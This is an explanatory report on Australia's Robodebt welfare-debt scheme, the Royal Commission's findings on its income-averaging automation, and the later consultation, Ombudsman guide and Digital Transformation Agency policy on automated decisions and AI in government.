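# The Robodebt Royal Commission and Australia's rules for automated decisions and AI in government

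## The Robodebt scheme and what the Royal Commission found about automation (2015 to July 2023)

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian Government ran from 2015 to 2020 to recover welfare payments. It compared the earnings that benefit recipients had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Where the two differed, it demanded money, often from people who owed nothing. The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, which pays benefits through its Centrelink service, was in charge of the scheme. The government gave up the method in November 2019, under pressure from a court case. In August 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, led by Catherine Holmes, a former Chief Justice of Queensland. She reported on 7 July 2023.

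Most of the Royal Commission's report concerns the conduct of ministers, officials and lawyers. One chapter covers automation and includes two recommendations: a consistent law for automated decisions across government, not just in welfare, and a body to audit those decisions. Australia has since written many policies on automated decisions and AI in government, but their connection to the two recommendations is less clear than it appears.

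### How the scheme raised a debt

The scheme used records the government already held. Each year, Human Services sent the tax office a file of benefit recipients, and the tax office matched each person to the annual pay figures employers had filed, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Software then compared those figures with what the person had declared while receiving benefits.

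Human Services had matched data in this way for years. When it found a mismatch, a compliance officer would check the person's file, then contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for detailed pay records. Officers handled about 20,000 such files a year, according to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Robodebt covered 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years and removed compliance officers from the process wherever possible.

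The department replaced the officer with a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain the difference. This reversed the burden of proof. Some people had to account for wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number to push people onto the website.

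If the recipient did not answer, could not explain the gap, or confirmed the annual figure, the software used income averaging, dividing the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had named, often a whole financial year. Wherever the averaged amount was more than a person may earn before their benefit starts to fall, the system assumed an overpayment, raised a debt and added a 10 per cent penalty. Human Services then took deductions from current benefits, called in debt collectors or seized tax refunds.

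An example with simplified rather than real rates shows what averaging does. A person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. The job ends, and the person spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
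|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Cut in benefit, on actual income | no benefit to cut | A$0 |
| Cut in benefit, on averaged income | no benefit to cut | A$450 |

The alleged debt is 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, and the penalty adds another A$585, but the person owes nothing. Averaging gets the annual total right but moves wages from the months when the person was working to the months when they were not. If the person had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, both methods would give the same result. The error can also favour the recipient. Under the same rates, someone on benefit all year who earns A$200 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose A$50, but the average of A$100 produces no cut.

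Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). It also had reason to expect averaging to be the normal outcome, because about 60 per cent of the people in its 2015 pilot never responded. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those reviewed through the online system.

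### Why the debts were unlawful

The Social Security Act 1991 bases benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that help arrives when it is needed. An average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight unless other evidence shows that their pay was steady. It was unlawful to treat an average as sufficient proof of a debt, though not every use of averaging was unlawful. The Act provides for it in a few defined situations, and officers had sometimes relied on it with the recipient's agreement. The penalty was also defective because it required proof that the person had failed to report income, and nobody had looked for that proof.

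Australian law offers two main ways to challenge a decision like this. In merits review, a new decision-maker reconsiders the case and makes the correct or preferable decision. In judicial review, a court decides only whether the original decision was lawful.

Merits review first exposed the flaw. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor sitting on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, held that averaged data could not by itself prove a debt, and other members reached the same view. Human Services did not appeal. It followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept using averaged data for everyone else. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, outsiders could not see how often the department was losing.

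The scheme did not face judicial review until 2019. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court that February, and Human Services recalculated it using other evidence, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Deanna Amato filed a second case in June. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the department had sent letters to an old address, raised a debt of A$2,754, and seized Amato's tax refund before she knew about the debt. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income, and the government settled.

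On 27 November 2019 the court declared that Amato's debt was "not validly made", that the seizure of the refund was invalid and that the penalty had no basis, as reported in The Guardian's *Government admits robodebt was unlawful as it settles legal challenge* (2019). It also declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Both sides had agreed to the orders, so there was no contested hearing, and formally the orders resolved only Amato's debt. They had wider force because the government now accepted that the averaging process was unlawful as well as inaccurate, as Amato's lawyers stressed in Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019). Eight days before the orders, the responsible minister had announced that averaging alone would no longer be grounds for a debt.

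Refunds for everyone else followed in 2020, while a class action was pending. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion of debts. The scheme also failed to save money. Budgets had counted on savings of A$4.772 billion, but the Attorney-General's Department puts the estimated savings at A$406 million and the costs at A$971 million, a net cost of about A$565 million. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and died by suicide, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

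### A rules-based system, and a patchwork of law

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of a computer system to make all or part of an administrative decision. The term includes software that recommends a decision, guides an official through the law and the facts, or automates part of the fact-finding, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee's chapter.

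Such software comes in two broad kinds. A rules-based system applies "if this, then that" instructions written by people, while a machine-learning system derives patterns from large numbers of examples. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) explains that machine-learning systems tend to be less predictable and to pick up the biases in their data.

Robodebt was rules-based throughout. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the government had hoped to use AI and consulted Data61, the data-science arm of the national science agency, which warned that the data might not be good enough.

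The faulty step in Robodebt was a division sum, so finding the fault did not require interpreting an opaque model. A policy that covers only AI, in the sense of systems that learn from data, would not have applied to Robodebt. The lawyer Raymond Sun told IDM at the time that it was "not technically an AI system", though the Commission's recommendations might still bear on AI regulation.

In its chapter on automation, the Commission strongly criticised the software's rigidity. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes its finding that the business rules, the written conditions and formulas applied to each case, left the system with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". Once programmers had coded the rules, the system kept applying them until somebody intervened. The Commission called the removal of the human element at the outset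 "a key factor in the harm it did". It warned that more sophisticated AI could do more harm because of its speed and scale, and because people would find it harder to trace where a failure began.

Its report also includes a call for systems with "human agency" at their centre. iTnews attributes the phrase to the Commission, while IDM attributes it to Elea Wurth, the Deloitte partner the Commission engaged to examine the data-matching. IDM's attribution is more specific and probably right.

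The Commission criticised the law on automated decisions as inconsistent. Parliament had amended many separate Acts to permit such decisions, but piecemeal, and without standards for which decisions to automate or proper arrangements for transparency, review and appeal. In social security, for example, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 already allowed the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and it treated a program's decision as the department head's own. Robodebt therefore had legal permission to automate decisions. But section 6A gave a program no more power than the department head had, so a program could not lawfully find a debt on averaged income alone if the department head could not.

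In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body on administrative law, published 27 best-practice principles for automated assistance in government decisions. *Computer says no* (2017), an article in the journal *The Judicial Review*, notes that the council was among the first bodies of its kind to address the subject. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for agencies later built on the council's work. The Commission found that Robodebt fell short of Principle 7, which concerns whether a system is faithful to the law it applies, because the Act required actual fortnightly income and the business rules used an average. The principles were advisory, and no one was responsible for enforcing them.

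### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

Recommendation 17.1, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) worded it, is that the Commonwealth "should consider legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework" for automation in government services. It attaches three conditions to any use of ADM:

- Anyone affected by a decision should have "a clear path" to seek review.
- The department's website should disclose the use of ADM and explain "in plain language" how it works.
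- Agencies should open their "business rules and algorithms" to "independent expert scrutiny".

In recommendation 17.2, the Commission said the Commonwealth "should consider establishing a body, or expanding an existing body", that could "monitor and audit" automated decision-making. The body would examine the technical side of these systems and their effects on "fairness, the avoiding of bias, and client usability".

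The Commission recommended only that the government "consider" both measures, so a government could accept both recommendations in full, spend years considering them and pass no legislation.

Robodebt's history also suggests that the conditions in 17.1 would not be enough by themselves. Recipients could already seek review, and some of them won, but the Commission concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, the independent office that investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the business rules in 2017 and reported that they accurately captured the legal requirements. Officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had first withheld contrary legal advice from the Ombudsman and then given a false explanation of it. Outside lawyers did recognise the problem. Carney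 saw the flaw, and the barrister Peter Hanks set out the case against the scheme at a public conference in July 2017. Their work is a fair argument for opening the rules to independent experts, as 17.1 proposes, and the Ombudsman's experience is a fair argument for giving an auditor stronger powers than the Ombudsman had.

Accounts of the report differ on whether it made 56 or 57 recommendations. The Commission's list has 56 numbered items. In its closing observations, the Commission also recommends repealing section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts Cabinet documents from release. The Commission includes this unnumbered recommendation in its total of 57, while the Australian Government counts 56 in its later response.

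### How far automation was to blame

Automation explains the scale of Robodebt. From September 2016, a process that had covered about 20,000 files a year sent 20,000 letters a week. Automation may also help explain the choice of method. The projected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, and annual totals were the data the department could process by computer without asking thousands of employers for payslips.

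Automation does not explain why the scheme was unlawful, because debts based on averaged tax data were unlawful even when staff raised them by hand. From July 2015, more than a year before the full online launch, staff ran a manual version of the scheme that also used averaged tax data when a recipient did not reply. In early 2017 Alan Tudge, then Minister for Human Services, reintroduced a manual step before any averaging, but the averaging continued. According to the Attorney-General's Department, it was used in between 52 and 66 per cent of debts over the three financial years from 2017–18.

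The people in charge had also received warnings. In 2014 a lawyer at Social Services advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing in February 2015 told Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later Prime Minister, that the proposal needed a change in the law. The version that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, knew that this was misleading and stayed silent, and that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by failing to make an obvious inquiry. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

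The Commission found that in January 2017 Campbell stopped work on a request for legal advice because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in a draft advice that this kind of averaging was not permissible. Officials never had the draft finalised, and the government continued to raise debts this way for more than a year.

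Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blamed the failure on poor human judgement about what the machine could do. That explanation is too kind, because several of the people involved understood the defect well enough to keep it out of documents. The Commission's remedies reflect this, with only two of its 56 numbered recommendations about automated decision-making, compared with 13 about government lawyers and six about the budget process.

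In *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney, whose tribunal decision the department had sidestepped, argues that the subsequent reforms offer individuals better protection and show some untested promise against systemic harm, but do little about the more powerful structural causes. Holmes had made a related point in the preface to her report, writing that preventing another Robodebt would depend on "the will of the government of the day".

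## The government's response, the consultation on a new law and the Ombudsman's guide (November 2023 to August 2025)

The Australian Government tabled its response in November 2023, four months after Holmes reported. It accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle, and rejected the one unnumbered recommendation, to end the exemption for Cabinet documents. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) uses "accepted in principle" for recommendations that the government wanted to meet in another way or think about further. The two recommendations on automation did not need that label, because Holmes had recommended only that the government consider a law and an auditing body.

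### What the government accepted

The response kept the outline of recommendation 17.1 but loosened its conditions.

| Royal Commission, July 2023 | Government, November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Consider legislative reform | Consider "opportunities for legislative reform" |
| There should be a clear path to review | Consider "review pathways" |
| Websites should disclose ADM and explain it in plain language | Consider transparency about ADM for the people it affects |
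| Business rules and algorithms should be available for independent expert scrutiny | Consider transparency "to enable independent scrutiny" |

The Commission left it open whether to legislate, but said its three conditions should hold wherever an agency automates decisions. The government turned them into topics for its own review of the law. It changed the third condition most, removing "business rules and algorithms" and the word "expert". It kept transparency about how automated processes operate, but did not specify the level of detail.

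In a case like Robodebt, the amount of detail the government publishes matters. A web page could have said accurately that Centrelink compares declared income with tax office records without alarming anyone, but any social security lawyer would have seen the problem in a published rule to divide annual income by the number of fortnights.

In the introduction to the same document, the government went further and committed to developing a "comprehensive and consistent legal framework" for ADM, in line with the Commission's principles. The ministers' press release, the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*, announced new money for the Attorney-General's Department to do that work. The government did not commit to passing a law or to any date.

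In response to recommendation 17.2, the government promised to "ensure there is appropriate oversight" of automation in service delivery, but only to consider whether a new or existing body should have the power to monitor and audit it. The response omitted "client usability", one of the effects the Commission wanted the body to examine. The government also planned to address the governance of ADM in its wider work on AI, which was an awkward fit because Robodebt contained no AI.

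The government set aside a modest A$22.1 million over four years for the whole response, and A$4.8 million a year after that. The Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2023–24* splits the four-year sum into A$19.7 million for the Attorney-General's Department and A$2.4 million for the Ombudsman. The department's share also had to cover other work, including A$5.2 million for the office that coordinates government legal services. *Robodebt ruins*, a trade press report by Brookes, put the combined cost of the ADM framework and the revival of the Administrative Review Council at more than A$10 million.

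A year later, the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 as "ongoing". By then the government had implemented five of the six recommendations on the budget process, which it could do by changing internal procedures. In the same month, the Senate committee inquiring into AI urged the government to implement both 17.1 and 17.2, and to draw on a consultation that the Attorney-General's Department had just opened.

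### 46 permissions to automate

The consultation began on 13 November 2024 with a discussion paper, the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). Officials had found 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise ADM, in fields that include social security, migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. The figure is a count of legal permissions rather than systems, and it leaves out regulations, some of which also authorise automation, and routine office software that needs no permission from Parliament. According to the department, most of the systems in use are fairly simple and rules-based.

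Parliament has added these permissions since 2001, when section 6A entered social security law, and they differ in wording and scope. Some refer to a "computer program", others to "electronic means". Some cover only specified decisions, while others extend to any administrative action under an Act. A number of them grant permission without safeguards, though Parliament has recently tended to include them.

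The department chose the Telecommunications Amendment (SMS Sender ID Register) Act 2024 as its example of fuller safeguards. The Act creates a register of the names that organisations display as the sender of a text message, so that scammers cannot use them. Under section 484K(5), if the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, arranges for a program to make decisions, its chair must announce the arrangement on the authority's website and identify the legal provisions involved. That duty covers half of the Commission's second condition, because the public learns that a program is deciding, but the subsection does not require the authority to explain how the program works.

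It was harder to decide which uses of a computer the new law should cover. In Australian administrative law, a "decision" usually means the final and operative one, as the High Court held in *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* in 1990. A conclusion that an official reaches along the way does not normally count, but software is often used at that stage. The department described a range of such uses. At one end, a program pulls data from a file for an official to read. In the middle, it analyses the data and prompts the official. At the other end, it recommends an outcome, and the official signs without any significant analysis.

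A law that covered only final decisions might not apply to that last case, even though the computer has in effect made the decision. Robodebt's averaging was an intermediate step, a finding about income that led to a debt, and from early 2017 the process again included some manual work. Under a narrow law, an agency could avoid the safeguards for such a system by having an official approve each debt. The department accepted that some automated steps affect the outcome so much that they may deserve the same safeguards as a final decision. It was concerned that a wider law would cost more, because agencies would have to comply even for actions that don't directly affect anyone's rights.

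The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, wanted the wider law. In *Use of automated decision-making by government*, a submission with the same title as the department's paper, Anderson (2025) argued that agencies can sometimes struggle to see all the effects of their actions, so they could wrongly conclude that an action affects nobody's rights and skip the safeguards. Anderson also warned that "a human in the loop" can be a deceptive protection. Officials find it hard to check how a system reached its output, and they come to trust the system, so they may simply approve whatever it produces.

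### Safeguards from design to review

The department set out options for each stage of a system's life, and attached possible exemptions to all of them.

An agency might have to assess the risks of an ADM system before launching it. Agencies already have a general duty to manage risk, so the new law could make clear that this duty covers ADM and name particular risks, such as those to privacy and human rights. Anderson saw some merit in this but doubted that a compulsory assessment would guarantee much. He thought it would work better as a supplement to a law that states plainly when agencies may and may not automate.

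Once the system is running, the agency might have to commission regular internal and external audits, keep good records and update the software when the law changes. Under one option for this stage, whoever controls a system would have to take reasonable steps to ensure that each decision rests on information "on which an officer could have made that decision". Robodebt's averaging rule would have failed this test, because no officer could lawfully have found a debt on averaged income alone. The department also offered a weaker option, under which the person in control need only "be satisfied" that the system would comply with administrative law, and Robodebt's managers could have said that they were.

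The department considered two ways of referring individual decisions to a human. A system could refer any case that does not fit its rules. Or, in sensitive areas, it could grant benefits itself but refer every potentially adverse decision to an official. The department objected to the second option because, where the law leaves no discretion, an official would reach the same result more slowly. That is a fair objection when the system's rule is correct, but an official might notice a wrong one, although Robodebt staff had manually raised debts based on averaged income.

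Officials might also gain a power to replace a computer's decision with a new one. The power could cover any decision that is wrong in law or fact, any decision where a preferable one was available, or only cases where the change helps the person. Most existing laws do not require an agency to correct an error it finds. The department suggested possibly requiring agencies to consider correcting errors, which would leave them free to decide against it. It also raised the situation of people who had relied on a computer's mistake, and pointed to existing laws that waive a debt if the person received the money in good faith and repaying it would cause them severe hardship.

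The new law could give everyone a right to merits review, both internally and by the Administrative Review Tribunal, the successor to the tribunal on which Carney sat. It could instead give a right to tribunal review alone, or allow tribunal review only where the same decision made by a human would already qualify for it. The last option would add nothing to the rights Robodebt's victims had. The department itself concluded that considerable harm can occur before complaints and appeals stop unlawful action.

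Recommendation 17.2 gets little attention in the paper. According to the paper, work on the framework would "inform" the government's thinking about an oversight body, but none of the nine consultation questions asked whether there should be one. Anderson objected to the delay and argued that the government should settle external oversight as part of the framework.

### The argument over publishing the rules

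The department discussed three levels of publication. Agencies could state on their websites that they use ADM, they could report statistics about it, or they could release the business rules and algorithms, as the Commission had recommended.

The department raised several objections to full release. Fraudsters could study the rules and shape a claim to get the result they want. Attackers might learn about a system's weaknesses, and suspects might learn how law enforcement works. Software suppliers have trade secrets to protect. Code would mean little to most readers, and some AI may have no rules to publish. The department suggested that agencies might instead publish the principles behind an algorithm, or case studies of how a system works.

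The fraud argument against publishing rules is strong for those that select people for investigation, since someone who knows the threshold can stay below it. It is much weaker for rules that calculate an entitlement, such as Robodebt's income averaging, because those are supposed to restate an Act that anyone can read. The department did not draw this distinction, and its list of dangers reads as a case against publishing either kind of rule.

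Anderson warned that a broad exemption for trade secrets would usually let commercial interests override transparency, because he expected agencies to buy most of their systems from commercial providers. He argued that if agencies do not publish the rules, somebody independent must be able to examine them. He pointed to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which already reviews security assessments by ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, while protecting their secret material.

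He also did not think that freedom of information law would fill the gap. In two state cases from 2022, one about a behavioural interview program and the other about software that calculated rent subsidies, people asked for information on how the system worked. Both requests failed because an outside company had the information and the government agency did not "hold" it.

Anderson replied to the point about incomprehensible code by saying that nobody needs a full technical description, and that a short, accurate account of the inputs and a simplified but accurate account of the rules would be enough. He suggested that the law could forbid an agency to use a system if it cannot give reasons for the system's decisions. His model was Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person. The EU's Court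 of Justice applied that article to an automated credit score in 2023, even though a human notionally made the final decision about the loan.

Notice to individuals was less contentious. The department worried that people would receive so many messages about trivial decisions that they would stop reading them. Anderson did not think this risk was serious enough to justify omitting notice, and proposed that agencies include it in the decision letter.

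### What the consultation produced

The consultation closed on 15 January 2025. The Attorney-General's Department reported the results in August in a three-page summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. It had received 41 public submissions and 20 responses to an online survey, and had held eight roundtables and three bilateral discussions. Participants included legal experts, computer scientists, state agencies, businesses and groups that speak for vulnerable people.

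The survey asked members of the public about their experience of ADM. The department translated it into seven languages but received only 20 replies. Thirteen respondents knew that agencies used ADM, six did not and one gave no answer. None wanted looser rules for computers than for humans. Even with a random sample of 20, the margin of error on the figure of 13 would be about 20 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random because people chose whether to take part. The answers can show that a concern exists, for instance that some people who cared enough to fill in a survey on ADM had not known the government used it, but not how common any view is among Australians or among people on benefits.

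The submissions and meetings carry more weight, but the summary gives only their themes, not how many participants raised each one. Participants wanted to know when agencies use ADM, to receive explanations they could understand, and to have access to human intervention and review. They wanted exemptions from the safeguards only in exceptional circumstances, such as national security, law enforcement or protecting someone from harm. Those examples do not include trade secrets, which were prominent in the discussion paper, though participants accepted exceptions to transparency for "sensitive information".

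The summary does not mention publishing business rules and algorithms, which the Royal Commission recommended in 2023 and the 2024 consultation paper presented as an option with many risks. It does not mention an oversight body either, and includes only a general statement that monitoring and auditing can help. The department announced no decisions and said it was considering the feedback.

### The Ombudsman's guide

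While the government considered a law, agencies continued to work from a guide on lawful automation. A group of federal agencies based it on the Administrative Review Council's 27 principles and first published it in February 2007, eight years before Robodebt began. The Ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department revised it together in 2019 and again in March 2025. The Commission endorsed some of the 2019 edition's advice on designing systems.

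The Commonwealth Ombudsman's current *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide* (2025) sets four tests for whether an action suits automation. An agency should not automate if doing so would breach administrative law; breach privacy, human rights or other legal requirements; make decisions less accurate; or significantly undermine public confidence in government. The guide also calls for an audit trail that records each step towards a decision, and for reasons in plain English. An agency that buys its software from a contractor keeps all of these responsibilities.

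The 2025 edition of the guide has three notable changes. A new section on remediation recommends that agencies plan before launch how they would find and repair errors on a large scale, including by waiving debts or other obligations in bulk. The guide now also refers agencies to the government's AI policy. And it is stricter about discretionary decisions, in which the law leaves the official a choice. In the 2019 edition, agencies were to "pay particular attention" to such decisions. Now they should avoid automating them until they have independent external legal advice. Two months earlier, Anderson had asked for an outright ban on automating them. The guide may be less strict because three agencies wrote it together.

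However, the new edition omits the 2019 edition's warning that authority for an automated decision is "beyond doubt" only if legislation specifically enables it. It still says agencies should identify their legal authority to automate.

The guide's section on remediation seems to apply a lesson from Robodebt, whose victims waited years for refunds. This is an inference, because the guide cites the Ombudsman's own reports on the scheme but not the Royal Commission.

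An appendix turns the advice into a ten-page checklist. Four of its questions, put to income averaging, would have exposed the fault:

| Question in the 2025 checklist, paraphrased | Answer for income averaging |
|---|---|
| Does automation compromise accuracy? | Yes. In the 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. |
| Does the law authorise the business rules, and has the policy owner verified this? | No. A lawyer at Social Services, the policy owner, had warned in 2014 that averaged debts might not be consistent with the Act. |
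| Do the rules copy the structure and detail of the legislation? | No. The Act works by the fortnight, and the rule began with a total that often covered a year. |
| Has the agency tested cases whose correct outcome it already knows? | A single test, of someone who works for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, would have been enough. |

Other questions would have let the scheme through. Robodebt had legal authority for automation in section 6A, and it had avenues of review.

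The checklist items are also "not mandatory", according to its introduction, and the Ombudsman can recommend changes to an agency but cannot order them. Agencies complete the checklist themselves, and in 2017 officials at Social Services withheld the answer to the second question from the Ombudsman. The guide does not give anyone outside an agency a right to see a completed checklist.

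## The Digital Transformation Agency's AI policy and its links to Robodebt (September 2024 to 2026)

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on digital projects, writes the government's compulsory rules on AI, whereas the Ombudsman's checklist is voluntary. Version 1.1 of the DTA's AI policy took effect on 1 September 2024, fourteen months after the Royal Commission reported, and the stricter version 2.0 replaced it on 15 December 2025. Both versions cover all "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", a legal category that includes government departments and Services Australia, with exceptions for defence and the intelligence agencies.

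### What ties the policy to Robodebt

Neither version of the policy names Robodebt in its introduction, principles or requirements. The documented links are in related papers. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's published response to recommendation 17.2 had already tied the governance of ADM to the government's work on AI. Information Age's *Govt commits to automation overhaul after robodebt* quotes the response's promise of oversight to ensure that "automated decision-making or artificial intelligence is ethical", wording that treats the two as one subject. The response to recommendation 15.5 gave the DTA a part in measuring the benefits of compliance measures that rely on technology, a check that was needed because Robodebt had cost more than it saved.

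The DTA also refers agencies to the Ombudsman's guide. On its Australian Government Architecture website, a collection of standards for digital projects, it tells agencies they are "encouraged" to apply the guide to any investment involving ADM. An appendix to version 2.0 of the AI policy lists the guide as a related framework.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) helps officials fill in a form that version 2.0 of the policy introduced. It names the Royal Commission, and an advisory note explains that the Attorney-General's Department is leading work on a legal framework for automated decision-making in response to recommendation 17.1.

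Any influence beyond this is inferred. The same guidance gives "independent expert scrutiny" as one reason to make AI explainable, and the drafters may well have taken that exact phrase from recommendation 17.1. But in text introducing version 1.1, the Digital Transformation Agency traces the policy to the government's consultations on safe and responsible AI. Owners, registers and impact assessments are also standard tools of AI governance, which Australia could have adopted without Robodebt.

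### From version 1.1 to version 2.0

Version 1.1 imposed three main duties and otherwise consisted mostly of advice. *Enable and prepare*, by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), required each agency to appoint an accountable official within 90 days to carry out the policy. That official had to tell the DTA about any new high-risk use of AI. The agency also had to publish a transparency statement about its use of AI within six months.

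Version 2.0 makes much of that advice compulsory and adds duties for each "use case", meaning a specific application of AI to a task.

| Subject | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Deadline in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | No duty | Agency must adopt a strategic position on AI and tell staff | 15 June 2026 |
| Responsibility | An accountable official for the agency | Also a named owner for each use case in scope | 15 December 2026 |
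| Internal register | Agencies should consider one | Compulsory, and shared with the DTA every six months | 15 December 2026 |
| Staff training | Strongly recommended | Compulsory for all staff | 15 December 2026 |
| Incidents | No duty | A process for handling them, and ways for staff and the public to report concerns | 15 December 2026 |
| Impact assessment | Agencies could join a pilot | Compulsory for use cases in scope, before deployment | New uses from 15 December 2026; existing uses by 30 April 2027 |

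The DTA urges agencies to act sooner where they can, but an agency could assess no systems for almost all of version 2.0's first year and still comply.

A use case is in scope if it meets any one of five criteria, which the Digital Transformation Agency lists in the policy's appendices:

- Its use, misuse or failure could do more than insignificant harm to people, organisations, the environment or the collective rights of cultural groups.
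- It will "materially influence" administrative decisions that affect any of them.
- The public could deal with it directly, or feel significant effects from it, without human review.
- Its design involves personal, sensitive or security-classified data.
- The DTA directs that it carries elevated risk.

The guidance's advice on notifying people explains that material influence includes full automation with little or no human oversight, systems that complete the first steps of an action before a human takes the last one, and systems that recommend a decision. The Attorney-General's Department had left open whether an ADM law should cover such intermediate steps. For AI, the DTA has taken the wider view that Anderson argued for, although in guidance and not in law.

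An officer first rates each in-scope use case for the likelihood and consequence of eight kinds of risk, before counting any new safeguards. The eight are poorer access to services, discrimination, stereotyping, general harm, privacy, two kinds of security risk, and damage to public confidence. The highest rating becomes the rating for the whole use case. If all eight are low, the assessment can end there with a second officer's approval. If any is medium or high, the agency must complete a full assessment, change the proposal until the risks are low, or drop it.

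According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, agencies have further duties for high-risk uses. A board or senior executive must govern these uses and review them at least every 12 months, and the agency using them must report them to the DTA once it decides to deploy them.

### Human responsibility and the right to review

Under the guidance, an agency generally needs "express legislative authority" before AI automates a decision under an Act, and it should take legal advice on any such plan. The Ombudsman's guide dropped a similar warning in March 2025. If an Act requires a minister to decide, the minister may fail in that duty by relying on AI output without proper validation.

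Agencies should also consider how the agency or the lawful decision-maker will remain responsible for a decision when AI analyses the data or recommends the result. They should ask whether the official can override the system and knows enough about its limits to judge its output, and who records the official's own reasoning where the law calls for judgement. These questions are better than asking whether a human signs at the end, because human involvement in Robodebt did not stop the income averaging.

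Under the DTA's guidance, an agency should tell people when AI has materially influenced an action that has a legal or significant effect on them, and explain how to challenge the action. Using AI should not reduce the rights to merits or judicial review that would apply if a human had made the decision. The agency should also have a person who can answer questions about the action in a court or tribunal. Nearly all of this advice uses "should", and the DTA warns that the guidance is neither legal advice nor permission to use AI.

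### Would the policy have covered Robodebt?

Version 2.0 takes its definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for some objective, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

Most of that definition fits Robodebt, which ran on computers, had an objective, took in data and produced debts. But on an ordinary reading, the software did not "infer" how to produce its output, because people had already decided how to turn annual pay into fortnightly income and the software did the division.

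The OECD's *What is AI?* complicates this answer because it presents AI as a continuum with no clear boundary. It includes "symbolic" systems, which reason from knowledge that people write down, such as a driving system with the rule that it must stop at a red light. It also says that inference generally means the step from input to output. Robodebt would meet that test, but the test alone is too broad because a spreadsheet would meet it too.

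Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside the policy, though the opposite is arguable. Australian officials treat software that calculates a payment from a legal formula as rules-based ADM, and regard AI as one type of ADM. The procedure also makes exclusion more likely, because agencies must check new *AI* use cases against the five criteria. A team that does not regard its software as AI has no reason to open the form, and there would be no record that anyone had considered whether it was AI.

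The policy's definition of AI is the main obstacle to applying the policy to Robodebt. If Robodebt had counted as AI, it would have met at least four of the five criteria: it could do serious harm, it materially influenced decisions about debts, it affected the public without human review, and it used personal data. Its unlawful debts would also have fitted the policy's definition of an AI incident, which includes harms from a breach of legal obligations.

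A full assessment would then have required officials to explain why the data suited the purpose, which is hard to do for annual totals in a scheme that pays by the fortnight. The guidance also recommends testing against clear criteria before deployment and choosing the higher risk rating when people disagree.

But the form is weak on the point where Robodebt failed. None of the eight initial risk ratings concerns whether the system applies the law correctly. General questions about legal frameworks and legal advice come in the last part of the full assessment, where officials should summarise only the subject of any advice, for example "privacy compliance", and not its content. The DTA has a good reason for this, because the government can lose its right to keep legal advice confidential if officials quote it. Yet officials completing the form for Robodebt in 2015 could have recorded that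 Social Services had advice about social security law without revealing that the advice was unfavourable, and the senior executive governing the scheme could have been Campbell.

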